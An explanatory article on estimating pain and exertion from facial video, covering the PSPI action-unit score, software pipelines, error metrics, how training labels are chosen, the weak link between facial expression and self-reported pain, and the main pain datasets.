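# Inferring Pain and Fatigue from Facial Video: Accuracy, Demographic Bias and Consent

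## How a camera estimates pain or effort from a face

Facial pain and effort estimation uses computer vision, the field that extracts information from images. A camera films a person's face, and software turns the movements of the brows, eyes, nose and mouth into a number or label, such as pain 9 out of 16, effort 6 out of 10, or "high". The camera records only visible movement, so the pain or effort score is an inference. Most of the methods come from pain research, and researchers have since applied them to rehabilitation exercise and fitness coaching.

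### Pain, exertion, fatigue and drowsiness

The International Association for the Study of Pain defines pain as an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience that accompanies actual or potential tissue damage, or resembles one that does. In *Computer Mediated Automatic Detection of Pain-Related Behavior*, Prkachin and Hammal (2021) highlight two notes on that definition, that pain is always personal and that speech is only one of the behaviours that express it.

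Exertion is how hard a person is working at the moment. Lopes, Pereira and Silva (2022), in *Perceived Exertion*, prefer Samuele Marcora's definition, the "conscious sensation of how hard, heavy, and strenuous a physical task is". This sensation depends mainly on the sense of driving one's limbs and on heavy breathing. People can tell it apart from pain and discomfort if they first get clear instructions.

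Fatigue is the loss of capacity that builds up with work. The review *Fatigue and Human Performance* distinguishes a measurable drop in performance from the sensations that accompany it, and both from longer-lasting tiredness. According to *Effect of the subjective intensity of fatigue and interoception on perceptual regulation*, people can feel fatigue at rest, whereas effort always refers to some task. Someone resting on a bench after the last set, for example, may be very fatigued but is making no effort.

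Drowsiness is the pull towards sleep. It gets confused with fatigue partly because "fatigue" has no agreed definition across fields and can also mean the result of lost sleep. Pattyn, Van Cutsem and colleagues (2018) complain about this in *Bridging Exercise Science, Cognitive Psychology, and Medical Practice*. So "fatigue detection" on a data sheet may describe a camera for drowsy drivers, and good results with drivers are not evidence that it can detect fatigue during a set of squats.

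Different buyers want to measure different things on this list. Clinics want to measure pain, especially in patients who cannot report it. *ReFace* (Gkikas, Fang and colleagues, 2026) lists critically ill adults, infants, elderly people in care homes, and people with cognitive impairments or communication disorders. Staff currently score these patients' pain by watching them and using checklists such as the Behavioral Pain Scale or the Neonatal Infant Pain Scale. Face-reading tools are already used in dementia care, and *Faces of Pain in Dementia* analyses more than 22,000 pain assessments from real-world use of one.

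Rehabilitation staff need to monitor exertion because pushing a patient too far can do harm. *Predicting Perceived Exhaustion in Rehabilitation Exercises Using Facial Action Units* (Kreis, Aguirre and colleagues, 2022) presents a system for the sit-to-stand test, in which a person repeatedly rises from a chair and sits down as fast as possible for two minutes. Heart rate is a weak guide in this test because it changes more slowly than the patient's condition during short, intense exercise.

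*SherpaAI* (Agarwal, Ghoshal and colleagues, 2026) describes a fitness coach that estimates pain from the face and fatigue from the voice, and reads heart rate from a smartwatch. A large language model (an AI system that generates text) then uses these measurements to suggest a rest or a lighter set. Facial video also interests employers as a way to measure workload. *Facial Movement Dynamics Reveal Workload During Complex Multitasking* (2026) proposes monitoring mental load in real time with ordinary cameras. Its models reached 85% accuracy when trained and tested on the same person but generalised poorly to other people, so they would need calibrating to each worker.

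### Asking the person

A model needs a reference measure for training and testing, and the obvious candidate is the person's own rating. For pain, *Survey on Pain Detection Using Machine Learning Models* (Fang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual scales. Patients give a number, typically from 0 to 10, on the Numerical Rating Scale and a word on the Verbal Rating Scale. On the Visual Analog Scale they mark a point on a line, commonly 100 mm long, and on the Wong-Baker scale they choose from a row of drawn faces.

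Pain ratings can't be compared the way lengths can. Prkachin and Hammal give the example of a patient who rated their back pain 8 before treatment and 4 afterwards. Nobody can tell whether that patient is in half as much pain. In one of their studies, people who had marked the end of the line labelled "worst pain imaginable" often chose a considerably milder description on a questionnaire at the end of the session.

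The standard scales for rating effort come from the Swedish psychologist Gunnar Borg. His first widely used scale runs from 6 to 20 because the resting and maximum heart rates of young adults are about 60 and 200 beats a minute. His later scale, the CR10, runs from 0 ("nothing at all") through 3 to 4 (moderate), 5 to 6 (strong) and 7 to 9 (very strong) to 10 (extremely strong). People can answer in decimals, and can go above 10 if the effort is worse than any they had felt before.

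The CR10 is a general intensity scale that can measure either pain or effort, depending on the instructions. In *Increase in prefrontal cortex oxygenation during static muscular endurance performance*, researchers pinned up two CR10 sheets, one for exertion and one for pain, and gave participants Marcora's definition to distinguish them. In *Exploring actual and perceived levels of physical activity intensity*, participants rated "how hard and strenuous you perceive the activity to be" and were told they would feel this mainly as muscle strain, muscle fatigue and breathlessness. A 6 under the first study's instructions probably doesn't mean quite the same thing as a 6 under the second's. Anyone buying a model trained on CR10 ratings should ask for the exact wording of the instructions.

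### Action units and the PSPI

Researchers use the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978, to describe a face without guessing at the feeling behind it. FACS breaks any expression into numbered visible movements called action units (AUs), such as AU4, which lowers the brows, and AU9, which wrinkles the nose. Prkachin and Hammal count 44 of them. Coders grade the strength of most units from A (a trace) to E (the maximum), which becomes 1 to 5 in calculations, with 0 for no movement. Learning the system takes about 100 hours, and coding takes roughly 100 times as long as the footage, so one minute of video takes more than an hour and a half. The time required is the main reason researchers wanted software to do the coding.

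FACS covers faces in general. The link to pain came from studies like *The structure, reliability and validity of pain expression* (2008), in which 129 people with shoulder pain moved their good and bad arms through a series of tests while a camera recorded them. Several movements told painful tests from painless ones, but brow lowering, tightening around the eyes, contraction of the muscles that lift the upper lip and wrinkle the nose, and eye closing hung together as a single action. The Prkachin and Solomon Pain Intensity score (PSPI) adds these up. *SynPAIN* (2025) gives it as:

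PSPI = AU4 + max(AU6, AU7) + max(AU9, AU10) + AU43

Here "max" means the larger of the two values. AU43, closed eyes, is either 0 or 1, and the others run from 0 to 5, so the highest possible score is 5 + 5 + 5 + 1 = 16. Take one face:

| Action unit | Movement | Grade | Points counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AU4 | brows lowered | 3 | 3 |
| AU6 | cheeks raised | 2 | none (AU7 is larger) |
| AU7 | eyelids tightened | 3 | 3 |
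| AU9 | nose wrinkled | 0 | none (AU10 is larger) |
| AU10 | upper lip raised | 2 | 2 |
| AU43 | eyes closed | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | | | **9 out of 16** |

The two "max" terms stop the formula from counting one squeeze of the eyes twice. They are easy to leave out. Fang and colleagues print the formula without them, and a programmer who added all six grades would score this face 11.

A PSPI score of nine is also very high. In one study that Prkachin and Hammal describe, the researchers sorted scores into none (0), trace (1), weak (2) and strong (3 or more), and in most pain recordings the great majority of frames show no pain. A high score does not necessarily match what the person feels. Rosenberg (2025) notes in *Objective Measurement of Musculoskeletal Pain* that the same facial movements occur in sadness and fear, and hard exercise produces some of them too. In the dementia data, raised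 cheeks were the most common movement in both high-pain episodes (39.7%) and low-pain episodes (24.3%).

### From video to score

Software replaces the human coder with a series of steps. An error in an early step carries through to the final number, which looks just as precise as it would without the error.

A detector searches each frame and draws a box around the face. Gkikas and colleagues then crop the box and resize it to 224 × 224 pixels. The crop holds less detail when the camera is farther away. Kreis and colleagues put theirs four metres from the chair, whereas in the cycling study *Affect and exertion during incremental physical exercise* a webcam sat 40 centimetres from the rider's face. Through the same lens, a face ten times as far away is a tenth as many pixels wide. A hand or a towel can hide the face, and other people can appear in the frame. Kreis and colleagues removed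 bystanders from their videos beforehand so that they would not have to work out whose face each measurement came from, but in a gym nobody would do this. Some exercises also turn the face away from the camera, such as the elbow plank in SherpaAI's routine, in which the face points at the floor.

**Locating landmarks.** A second program marks fixed points on the face, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. *OpenFace 3.0* (Hu, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source toolkit that does this with a neural network, which produces a probability map for each landmark and uses it to find the landmark's position. On a standard set of photographs, its average error is 2.87% of the distance between the outer corners of the eyes. If those corners are 9 cm apart, the error is about 2.6 mm, which is not negligible compared with a faint lowering of the brow. On a set that includes covered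 faces, make-up, blur and odd lighting, the error rises to 4.02%.

The software aligns the face by rotating and scaling it so that the eyes are level and in the same place in every frame. Some systems, including OpenFace 3.0, do this before locating the detailed landmarks. Alignment can straighten a tilted head, but it cannot recover the half of the face that a turned head hides. When Hu and colleagues tested emotion recognition, a related task, a specialised model was right 62.7% of the time on nearly frontal faces and 57.4% on faces turned more than 45 degrees. Their own toolkit's accuracy fell less, from 60.2% to 58.6%.

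**Measuring action units.** Some systems estimate the action units, as a human coder would, and compute pain or effort from them. Hu and colleagues report F1 scores of about 60% for detecting action units on two standard datasets. F1 combines the share of real movements that the software catches with the share of its detections that are correct, so a score of 60% means many errors. The previous version scored 50% and 53%, and the best specialised model scored 66%. These scores measure only whether the software detects that a movement is present, but PSPI also requires the movement's strength. Bouazizi, Feghoul and colleagues (2025), in *A Non-Invasive Approach for Facial Action Unit Extraction*, estimate presence and strength from 478 landmark positions, without using the image, and reach an F1 of 79% on the main units in a different dataset.

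Two problems with this route are avoidable. *Creative problem solving and facial expressions* lists the 17 action units that the previous version, OpenFace 2.0, outputs. They include AU45, a blink, but not AU43. PSPI counts the eyes as closed only if they stay shut for more than half a second, or 15 frames at 30 frames a second, so the builder has to write a rule to detect this or lose one of the scale's 16 points. OpenFace also estimates each person's neutral face from about 300 frames, which is 12 seconds at the 25 frames a second that Kreis and colleagues used. Their participants began the test rested. If a user switches the camera on halfway through a hard set, the baseline would be a strained face, and later strain would look smaller than it is.

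The other approach skips action units and trains a neural network directly on images with pain labels. Gkikas and colleagues feed ten-second clips to a transformer, a type of network that learns which parts of its input to weigh against each other, and it classifies the pain as none, low or high. SherpaAI crops the face from a single photograph and classifies it with ResNet-18, a fairly small image network. This approach avoids errors in measuring action units, but it is hard to check which part of the picture produced the answer. The network may also rely on anything that happened to correlate with pain in the training images, including lighting. A single photograph has no timing information, so a blink and a wince with closed eyes can look alike.

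**Smoothing.** Estimates jitter from frame to frame. The simplest remedy is a moving average, which replaces each value with the mean of the values around it. A live system has to wait for the later frames, so a window *w* frames wide delays each estimate by (*w* − 1)/2 frames. Kreis and colleagues used 49 frames, a delay of about one second. Without smoothing, their model had very little predictive power, and halving the window more than doubled its error. Some of this benefit may be an artefact, because they put frames from the same people in both the training and test data, and smoothing makes neighbouring frames more alike. Their best filter needed the complete recording, so it can't be used for live coaching.

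The last step turns the measurements into a score, using either a fixed formula such as PSPI or a model trained on ratings. Kreis and colleagues asked each person for a CR10 rating every 30 seconds, up to four in total, and drew a straight line through the ratings to give each of thousands of video frames a value. Some participants unexpectedly started to grin during the test, probably because the situation was odd, and predictions got worse when the researchers included these participants.

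SherpaAI's network assigns a probability to each of three pain levels, but the software passes only the most likely level, without its probability, to the language model that plans the next set. The language model therefore receives the same "High" whether the probabilities are 40%, 35% and 25% or 98%, 1% and 1%.

### Reading the error figures

The accuracy of a yes-or-no output has two basic measures. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the system flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves unflagged. An early system that Prkachin and Hammal describe had a sensitivity of 82%, because it flagged 82% of the video frames that human coders had scored as pain. It also flagged 30% of the painless frames, so its specificity was 70%. Both figures are needed, since a program that flagged every frame would have a sensitivity of 100% but a specificity of 0%.

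When a model estimates a number on a scale, its mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between the estimates and the true values, whether the estimates are too high or too low. Suppose four people rate their effort 2, 4, 6 and 8, and a model predicts 3, 4, 6 and 7. It is off by 1, 0, 0 and 1, so the MAE is 0.5 points. The size of the MAE depends on the units of the scale. Kreis and colleagues divided the CR10 by ten before training, so the MAE of 0.106 that one of their models reached with the 49-frame moving average is about one Borg point. That model had already trained on other frames of the same people.

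R², the coefficient of determination, compares the model with the laziest possible rival, which always guesses the average:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of the squared errors from always guessing the average)

R² is 1 for a perfect model, 0 for one that does no better than always guessing the average rating, and negative for one that does worse. In the example, the average rating is 5, so guessing it every time gives errors of 3, 1, 1 and 3, whose squares add up to 20. The model's squared errors add up to 2, so R² = 1 − 2/20 = 0.9.

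If four people find the exercise about equally hard and rate it 4, 5, 5 and 6, a program that prints 5 whatever the video shows again has an MAE of 0.5, but its R² is 0.

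## Choosing what the estimate should match

A small error means only that a model reproduces its labels, the answers developers supplied for training and testing. Whether its output reflects pain or effort depends on where those labels came from.

Suppose a man's face hardly changes during a hard set of squats. He rates the effort 8 out of 10. A trained coder gives the video a PSPI of 1, and a trainer watching the same video guesses 3 out of 10. The load was 80% of the most he can lift. None of these values is a mistake, but models trained on each kind would learn to give different outputs for the same clip.

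Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn’t Making It*, criticize research on facial expressions for conflating how people produce expressions, how accurately observers infer the feelings behind them, and how observers respond to expressions regardless of what the person feels. Buyers of "pain detection" software should find out which of these questions the developers worked on.

### Where labels come from

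Self-report is the strongest candidate for the estimate to match, because pain and effort are things a person feels. Rosenberg calls it the gold standard for patients who can communicate, and perceived exertion is a self-rating by definition. It is also inexpensive to collect. Its weaknesses go beyond the wording of the scale, because one person's 5 can be another's 7. *Assessing how individuals conceptualize numeric pain ratings* (Wiederien, Wang and Frey-Law, 2024) tested a six-item questionnaire for this problem, which asks people what number they would give to various mild, moderate and severe pains. A developer could ask each new user such questions.

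People's pain ratings also change with the reactions they see in others. Prkachin and Hammal describe early experiments by the psychologist Kenneth Craig in which people rated electric shocks as less painful after seeing someone else tolerate them well, and as more painful after seeing someone tolerate them badly. In *Vicarious facilitation of facial responses to pain*, participants' ratings of heat changed with the facial expressions they were looking at. Ratings also provide few labels, since a 30-second set filmed at 25 frames a second gives 750 frames but only one rating. A developer therefore needs many sets from many people to collect a useful number.

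Trained coders solve that problem, since they can score every frame. On the shoulder-pain recordings that most of the field has used, Prkachin and Hammal report an agreement between coders of 0.95, where 1 would mean that they matched on every movement. But PSPI records only part of what the face shows. A review of 37 studies that they cite found that mouth opening reliably separates pain from no pain, and PSPI leaves it out. That omission may help during exercise, because people breathing hard open their mouths anyway. PSPI also adds together movements that may mean different things. Tightening around the eyes is mostly associated with how strong a pain is, and movement of the brows and upper lip with how unpleasant it is. A model that matched PSPI perfectly would be useful for scoring video quickly and without fatigue, but its scores would be no closer to the person's experience than a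 human coder's.

A cheaper option is to show people the clips and ask how much pain the person seems to be in. Prkachin and Hammal find it "somewhat surprising" that so few developers do this. Observers need much less time than coders and take in the expression as a whole, and developers can add observers until the average rating is steady. When a second observer rated 210 of the shoulder-pain videos, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.80. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 that they are unrelated.)

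Observers tend to miss mild pain, however. *Discordant Relationship Between Evaluation of Facial Expression and Subjective Pain Rating* compared observers' ratings with self-reports in 108 samples from 12 volunteers. The two correlated significantly only when the volunteers rated their pain at 30 or more out of 100. Below that, observers mostly saw no pain. A model trained on such ratings would learn to score mild pain as no pain. Averaging the ratings of more observers would not fix this, because errors that observers share, such as racial bias in judging pain, would stay in the labels.

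The last option is to use the strength of whatever causes the pain or effort, such as the temperature of a heated probe or the weight on a bar. The researcher knows this label before recording starts, and no one has to judge it. It can work well in a laboratory. In *Specific Behavioral Responses Rather Than Autonomic Responses*, which covered people with and without intellectual and developmental disabilities, stimulus strength correlated with coded facial movement and self-report, but with none of the recorded automatic bodily responses, such as heart rate.

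The same stimulus does not hurt everyone equally, so pain laboratories usually set the heat relative to each person's pain threshold. The equivalent in a gym is a percentage of the person's best lift. Even then, lifting 80% of that best feels quite different on the second repetition than on the tenth, while the training label stays the same. A model trained on load would at best learn to estimate the load, which the user already knows.

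### How closely the face follows felt pain

The choice of label matters because visible pain behaviour is only weakly related to self-reported pain. Labus, Keefe and Jensen (2003), in *Self-reports of pain intensity and direct observations of pain behavior*, pooled 85 results from 29 studies and found an average association of z = 0.26. If z is the usual Fisher transform of a correlation, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25, so ratings and behaviour share about 6% of their variation. "Pain behaviour" here includes actions such as guarding a sore limb as well as facial expressions.

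The link between pain ratings and observed behaviour was stronger for acute pain (z = 0.35) and for ratings taken soon after the observation (z = 0.40, or about 14% of the variation). The timing result is a good reason to ask for a rating straight after each set rather than at the end of the session. The observers' amount of training made no significant difference, which suggests that the limit lies more in the behaviour than in the observers' skill. If so, better software would not remove it.

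Those figures mix differences between people with changes within one person. Picard, Kunz and colleagues (2024) studied changes within people in *A distributed brain response predicting the facial expression of acute nociceptive pain*. They analysed data from 34 healthy young adults, who each received 16 painful heat pulses on the leg in a brain scanner. Each person's pulses were all the same temperature, about 48 °C, but the participants did not know this. Participants rated each pulse, and two certified coders scored their faces.

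The pain ratings explained 0.8% of the variation in facial response (R² = 0.008). When the statistical model also accounted for who the person was, it explained 74%. The strength of a facial response therefore depended mostly on the person and gave almost no indication of whether one pulse hurt more than the last.

That result needs careful interpretation, because holding the heat constant removes most of the variation that a correlation depends on. Picard and colleagues point out that expression generally does increase with pain ratings when the stimulus gets stronger. So a camera may well be able to tell no pain from severe pain but not a 7 from an 8. A coaching app often needs that finer distinction, since it has to determine whether this set hurts more than the previous one at the same weight.

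The brain scans support the same conclusion. Earlier studies had identified patterns of brain activity that track, for example, reported pain or its unpleasantness. None of the four that Picard and colleagues tested correlated significantly with facial response (0.02 to 0.07). A new pattern, which they trained on the coded faces, had a correlation of 0.54 in participants not used for training, although it predicted the strongest expressions poorly. Verbal reports and facial expressions seem to be partly separate outputs of the same experience, so choosing a label means choosing one of them.

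### People who show little

In a session before the scan, 13 of Picard and colleagues' 34 participants showed a facial response to no more than 20% of painful pulses. These 13 had normal sensitivity to heat, and the researchers say this proportion of participants is typical. Even a perfect reader of facial expression would have missed at least 80% of their painful pulses.

Even expressive people have blank faces much of the time when they are in pain. Kunz, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Brain mechanisms associated with facial encoding of affective states*, excluded facially stoic volunteers in advance and gave the rest four two-minute spells of pulsing heat. The 23 people in the final analysis rated it 78 out of 100 on average. Their faces showed pain for 142 of the 480 seconds, in bursts that lasted five seconds on average. A system that takes one photograph at a random moment, as SherpaAI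 might during a plank, would catch a pain expression about three times in ten, even with the least expressive people excluded.

Prkachin and Hammal describe facial expression as a "late signaling system". Pain that shows on a face is probably significant, but a blank face is not evidence that the person is not in pain. For a blank face, "no visible sign of pain" would be a more accurate software message than "pain: 0".

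One remedy is to measure how expressive each person is. Prkachin and Hammal describe a system that divides an observer's rating of someone's pain by that person's own rating, and uses the ratio to adjust later estimates. The system needs earlier ratings from the same person, so it can't adjust estimates for a new user. It also can't help someone whose face doesn't change with pain, because the adjusted estimate won't change either.

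### Holding expression back and letting it out

Kunz and colleagues explain part of this variation with a "gate" in the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain, which helps restrain impulses. While their participants' faces showed pain, activity rose in areas that control facial movement and process pain, and fell in prefrontal areas. Scans can't show which change caused which, but Kunz and colleagues also cite an experiment in which magnetic pulses made prefrontal areas less excitable and facial expressions of pain grew stronger. They believe that babies grimace by reflex and gradually learn restraint in childhood, as they find out when it is acceptable to show pain.

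Alcohol weakens restraint, so it is a good test of the idea. In *Alcohol-Induced Disinhibition of Facial Responses to Pain*, Lautenbacher, Horn-Hofmann and colleagues (2025) gave 41 healthy adults a placebo, a smaller dose and a larger dose of alcohol in three laboratory sessions, in random order. Neither the participants nor the experimenter was told which drink was which, but nearly everyone guessed when they had been given alcohol. Before and after each drink, the participants rated painful heat pulses while a camera filmed them.

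Pain ratings did not change significantly in any session. After the larger dose of alcohol, which gave an average breath alcohol level of 0.72 parts per thousand, facial responses to the painful heat grew stronger, while responses to harmless warmth did not. This came from lowered brows and raised upper lips, both of which increase the PSPI score. A model trained to match PSPI would therefore have given higher pain estimates for people whose own ratings had not changed significantly.

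There is less evidence that weaker restraint caused the increase. Participants also had to look away from a shape that appeared on a screen. Those whose correct glances slowed most after drinking tended to show larger increases in expression (a correlation of 0.316, p = 0.044), but the number of glances in the wrong direction was unrelated to facial change. Some support comes from *The Influence of Executive Functioning on Facial and Subjective Pain Responses*, in which older adults with poor inhibitory control showed more pain on their faces than those with average control but gave similar pain ratings.

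The evidence closest to a workout comes from *The influence of communication goals and physical demands*, in which 50 people with musculoskeletal conditions lifted the same series of weights twice, once estimating how heavy each object was and once rating their pain. They showed more communicative pain behaviour, which includes facial expression, when rating pain, but this behaviour did not correlate with their ratings. Protective behaviour, such as guarding, did correlate with the ratings, and it changed with the physical demands of the lift but not with what they were asked to judge.

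A coaching app that asks about pain during a set probably changes the facial expression it is filming, so developers should ask at the same points when collecting training data and when the app is in use. For lifting, filming the whole body may work better than filming the face.

### The dispute over reading inner states from faces

Proponents of facial measures start from the fact that nobody can measure pain directly. Prkachin and Hammal argue that rating pain on a scale is also behaviour, and that people control it very well. They count stoicism among the distortions in these ratings, since men routinely report less pain than women and nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from sensitivity and how much from upbringing. Lautenbacher and colleagues adopt Thomas Hadjistavropoulos and Craig's argument that facial responses are more automatic than words and less subject to deliberate control.

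The same few movements also recur across very different groups. In Kunz and colleagues' review of 37 studies, an open mouth and all the PSPI movements except closed eyes distinguished pain from no pain in both laboratory and clinical studies, whether or not participants were cognitively impaired. Researchers using other coding systems find much the same movements in newborns and young children, and the other animals studied so far show similarities.

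The argument is strongest for people who cannot give a usable pain rating, which may include people with dementia. *Pain Cues in People With Dementia*, a 2025 review, lists the PSPI, wincing and a raised upper lip among the cues associated with pain. The evidence was mixed for "grimacing", which many carers would look for.

The best-known objection comes from *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), by Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, they reviewed more than 1,000 published findings on anger, sadness, happiness, disgust, fear and surprise. They found three faults with the common belief that each emotion has its own telltale face. People often feel an emotion without making the expected face (low reliability), they make the same face for other reasons (low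 specificity), and researchers have not done enough to find out how culture and context affect the link between faces and emotions (limited generalisability).

Pain is not on their list of six emotions. Researchers have no instrument for inducing sadness equivalent to heating someone's skin by a known amount, which they can repeat and be fairly sure hurts. They can therefore test the link between pain and facial expression much more directly, and the results mostly support the sceptics on reliability. Kunz and colleagues, who are pain researchers, cite Barrett's review when they discuss their 30% figure. They also rule out weak pain as an explanation, since their participants were in moderate to strong pain throughout.

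Facial signs of pain are somewhat more specific. Kunz, Peter and colleagues (2013), in *Pain and Disgust*, used heat to provoke pain and pictures to provoke disgust in 60 people, and coded their facial movements. Nearly the same individual movements appeared in both states, but in different strengths and combinations. Pain mostly showed as tightening around the eyes, alone or with lowered brows. These differences can separate pain from disgust, but PSPI loses much of this information by adding the movements into a single total. A model that receives the separate action units has a better chance of distinguishing the two.

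Of the three, pain has the strongest case for generalisability, because its facial expression recurs across ages and levels of cognitive impairment. The case is weaker for ethnicity, and Prkachin and Hammal criticise many pain datasets for including incomplete demographic information or none.

The emotion researchers who disagree with Barrett also have large datasets. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, researchers recorded people in North America, Europe and Japan as they reacted to 2,185 evocative videos. Facial responses predicted the average experience of each video very accurately, and facial movements largely had common meanings across the cultures, but individuals varied a great deal. The two sides disagree less here than their tone suggests, because an average over many viewers can be accurate even when a guess about any one of them is poor. The average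 is useful to a film studio testing a trailer, but a physiotherapist needs an accurate estimate for one patient.

### Matching the label to the purpose

The label should be the thing that somebody will act on. If a coach will ease off when the user is suffering, the model should match the user's own rating, and a high correlation with PSPI is no substitute. Each label also limits how accurate a model can look, or how much its accuracy can mean:

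| Purpose | Label | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Coaching or rehabilitation with people who can speak | Self-report straight after each set | Pain behaviour shares roughly 6% to 14% of its variation with ratings; calibrating to the person may raise this |
| Replacing manual coding in research | Coders' action units, kept separate | Agreement between coders, 0.84 to 0.95 in the studies above |
| Alerting staff to pain in people who cannot report it | Average of several observers, checked against coded action units | Correlation of about 0.89 with one observer or 0.94 with the average of two; mild pain mostly missing |
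| Checking that a model responds to a known cause | Stimulus strength or workload | Expressive people showed pain in about 30% of painful seconds |

The observer figures assume that each observer's score is a shared judgement plus random error of the same typical size. The correlation of 0.80 between two observers then means that 80% of the variation in each one's scores comes from the shared judgement. A model that reproduced this judgement perfectly would correlate with either observer at √0.80, or about 0.89, and with the average of the two at 0.94. A developer who reports 0.95 against a single observer has probably fitted the model to that person's habits or tested it on clips used to train it.

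The limit on how closely a model can match self-reported pain is less firm. Software can score the speed and timing of small movements that human observers can't, so a model might find some signal that the pooled studies missed. Still, a vendor who claims near-perfect agreement with strangers' pain ratings is claiming a much closer link between facial movement and self-reported pain than researchers have found, and should explain how the model achieves it.

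A model trained on self-report is useful when the person can't be asked how they feel, as in the middle of a heavy repetition or after a stroke that has taken away speech. A lifter who has just put the bar down can answer in two seconds, more accurately than any camera could guess. A stroke patient who can't speak can't supply training labels either, so developers have to train on other people and hope that the same link between face and feeling holds. They can check this only with people who can still speak, so any dataset should include self-reports wherever participants can give them, even when the model will learn from something else.

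## Choosing a pain model and reading its reported accuracy

Most developers train on one of a handful of public datasets instead of collecting their own labels. The makers of those datasets decided whom to film, what the source of pain would be and what would count as the correct label. Those decisions explain much of why reported accuracy is 99% for one pain model and 56% for another.

### The datasets behind most models

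Researchers use the UNBC-McMaster archive, the public part of the shoulder-pain recordings, more than any other dataset. *Painful Data* (Lucey, Cohn and colleagues, 2011) documents its 200 videos of 25 patients, who stood and moved one arm at a time as far as they could. Certified coders scored all 48,398 frames for PSPI. The patients rated the worst pain of each movement, and an observer rated each video from 0 to 5.

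Little of this footage shows pain. Coders gave 40,029 frames a PSPI of 0, so a program that always answers "no pain" is right 83% of the time. Only 251 frames, about one in 190, score 9 or more. The patients also looked almost straight at the camera, within 10 degrees in close to 90% of frames and within 20 degrees in over 99%. This archive therefore gives a model hardly any training examples of faces filmed from steep angles, such as from a phone on a gym floor.

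The archive's labels often differ for the same video. Observers saw no pain in 92 of the 200 videos, but patients gave a rating of 0 in only 35. Lucey and colleagues show four patients. Three reached a peak PSPI of 6 and rated their pain 9, 6 and 6. The fourth reached more than twice that PSPI and rated the pain 7. A vendor who reports a result "on UNBC-McMaster" should therefore say which label the model predicts.

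BioVid is a dataset of healthy volunteers exposed to painful heat. Its distributor, the research group Neuro-Informationstechnik, lists 90 participants. *OpenAHBU* (2026) describes a face-analysis toolkit whose developers used BioVid for the toolkit's pain function. Their main selection has 8,700 clips of 5.5 seconds from 87 people, with 20 clips per person at each of five heat levels, the lowest a painless 32 °C. The classes are equal in size, so random guessing would be 20% accurate. Each clip is labelled by heat level, regardless of the volunteer's expression. BioVid also has a part in which participants posed pain, so it matters which part a developer used.

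For AI4Pain, researchers at the University of Canberra applied electrical stimulation to the forearms and hands of 65 volunteers. They set "low pain" at the level where each person began to feel pain and "high pain" at the most that person would tolerate. According to AI4Pain's *Data and Protocol*, the training set has 41 people, the validation set (used to compare versions of a model) has 12, and the test set has 12.

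*A Pain Assessment Framework based on multimodal data and Deep Machine Learning* (2025) lists 65 AI4Pain recordings of no pain, 780 of low pain and 780 of high pain. A program that always answers "high" would therefore be right 48% of the time, well above the 33% that people usually quote as chance for three classes. *The AI4Pain Grand Challenge 2025* replaced face video with skin conductance, pulse, breathing and blood oxygen, so scores from that edition don't measure how accurately a model infers pain from face video.

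*The Delaware Pain Database* (Mende-Siedlecki, Qu-Lee and colleagues, 2020) contains photographs of posed pain. Volunteers aged 18 to 34 imagined painful events and posed the face they would make at pain levels of 2, 5 and 8 out of 10. The researchers kept mostly the poses for 8 because the milder ones were too faint. Online raters then judged what each face resembled, and only 38% of the expressions looked more like pain than like any other emotion. The public set has 229 of these pain photographs and 240 neutral ones.

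Mende-Siedlecki and colleagues defend posing by arguing that it gave them a large and varied set of faces, that viewers usually can't tell real from posed pain, and that both involve similar action units. Fernandes-Magalhaes, Carpio and colleagues, in *Pain E-motion Faces Database (PEMF)*, also found that viewers couldn't tell real from posed pain, but their viewers rated the posed faces as more intense. That may not matter much for studying how people judge pain, the purpose of the Delaware images. But a coaching app trained on them would have learned from exaggerated faces, with no examples of the mild wince it most needs to detect.

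EmoPain is the closest of these datasets to exercise. In *EMOPAIN Challenge 2020* (2020), 18 people with chronic low back pain and 22 healthy people stood on one leg, reached forward, bent down, and sat down and stood up.

| Dataset | People | Source of pain | Label | Score for always giving the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNBC-McMaster | 25 | Moving a sore shoulder | PSPI per frame; self-report and observer rating per video | 83% (pain or no pain, per frame) |
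| BioVid | 87 | Heat | Heat level | 20% (five levels) |
| AI4Pain | 65 | Electrical stimulation | Stimulation level | 48% (three levels) |
| Delaware | 240 | None; posed | Viewers' ratings | 51% (neutral or pain) |

Lucey and colleagues prohibit commercial use of the UNBC-McMaster dataset, and Neuro-Informationstechnik releases BioVid for non-commercial research only. A vendor who quotes accuracy on either dataset should explain what data trained the product on sale, because if it was trained on different data, the quoted accuracy is for a different model.

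### Types of model

The oldest approach measures facial movements and feeds the measurements to a simple classifier, such as a support vector machine, which fits the boundary that best separates pain from no pain. Its advantage is that a person can check a measurement, such as a lowered brow, by looking at the video.

A pain index calculated from facial movements can be inaccurate because software mismeasures the movements. Mende-Siedlecki and colleagues had a trained coder check the OpenFace software on 100 of their images. Among the faces that did not look mainly like pain, the coder found a wrinkled nose in 28% and OpenFace found one in 56%. The pain index correlated with viewers' pain ratings at 0.75 when built from the coder's scores and at 0.58 when built from OpenFace's. Talking can also register as lowered brows and tightened eyelids, which is a problem in rehabilitation sessions,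 where people talk.

Networks that analyse single images have largely replaced this approach. Developers usually take a network already trained to recognise general visual features and adjust it on pain images. Accuracy on people left out of training has improved only modestly. Lucey and colleagues (2011) reported an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 0.84 for such patients, using a support vector machine. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen pain frame a higher score than a randomly chosen painless one. Random guessing scores 0.5, however rare pain is. Lin, Mehraban and colleagues (2025) reached 0.86 on the same two-class task in *Pain in 3D* with a modern vision transformer, although they trained on fewer patients at a time.

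ViTPain takes two pictures as input, one of the face to be scored and one of the same person with a neutral expression. The neutral picture helps it distinguish a person's resting frown from a frown of pain. A fitness app could easily do the same by photographing the user before the warm-up.

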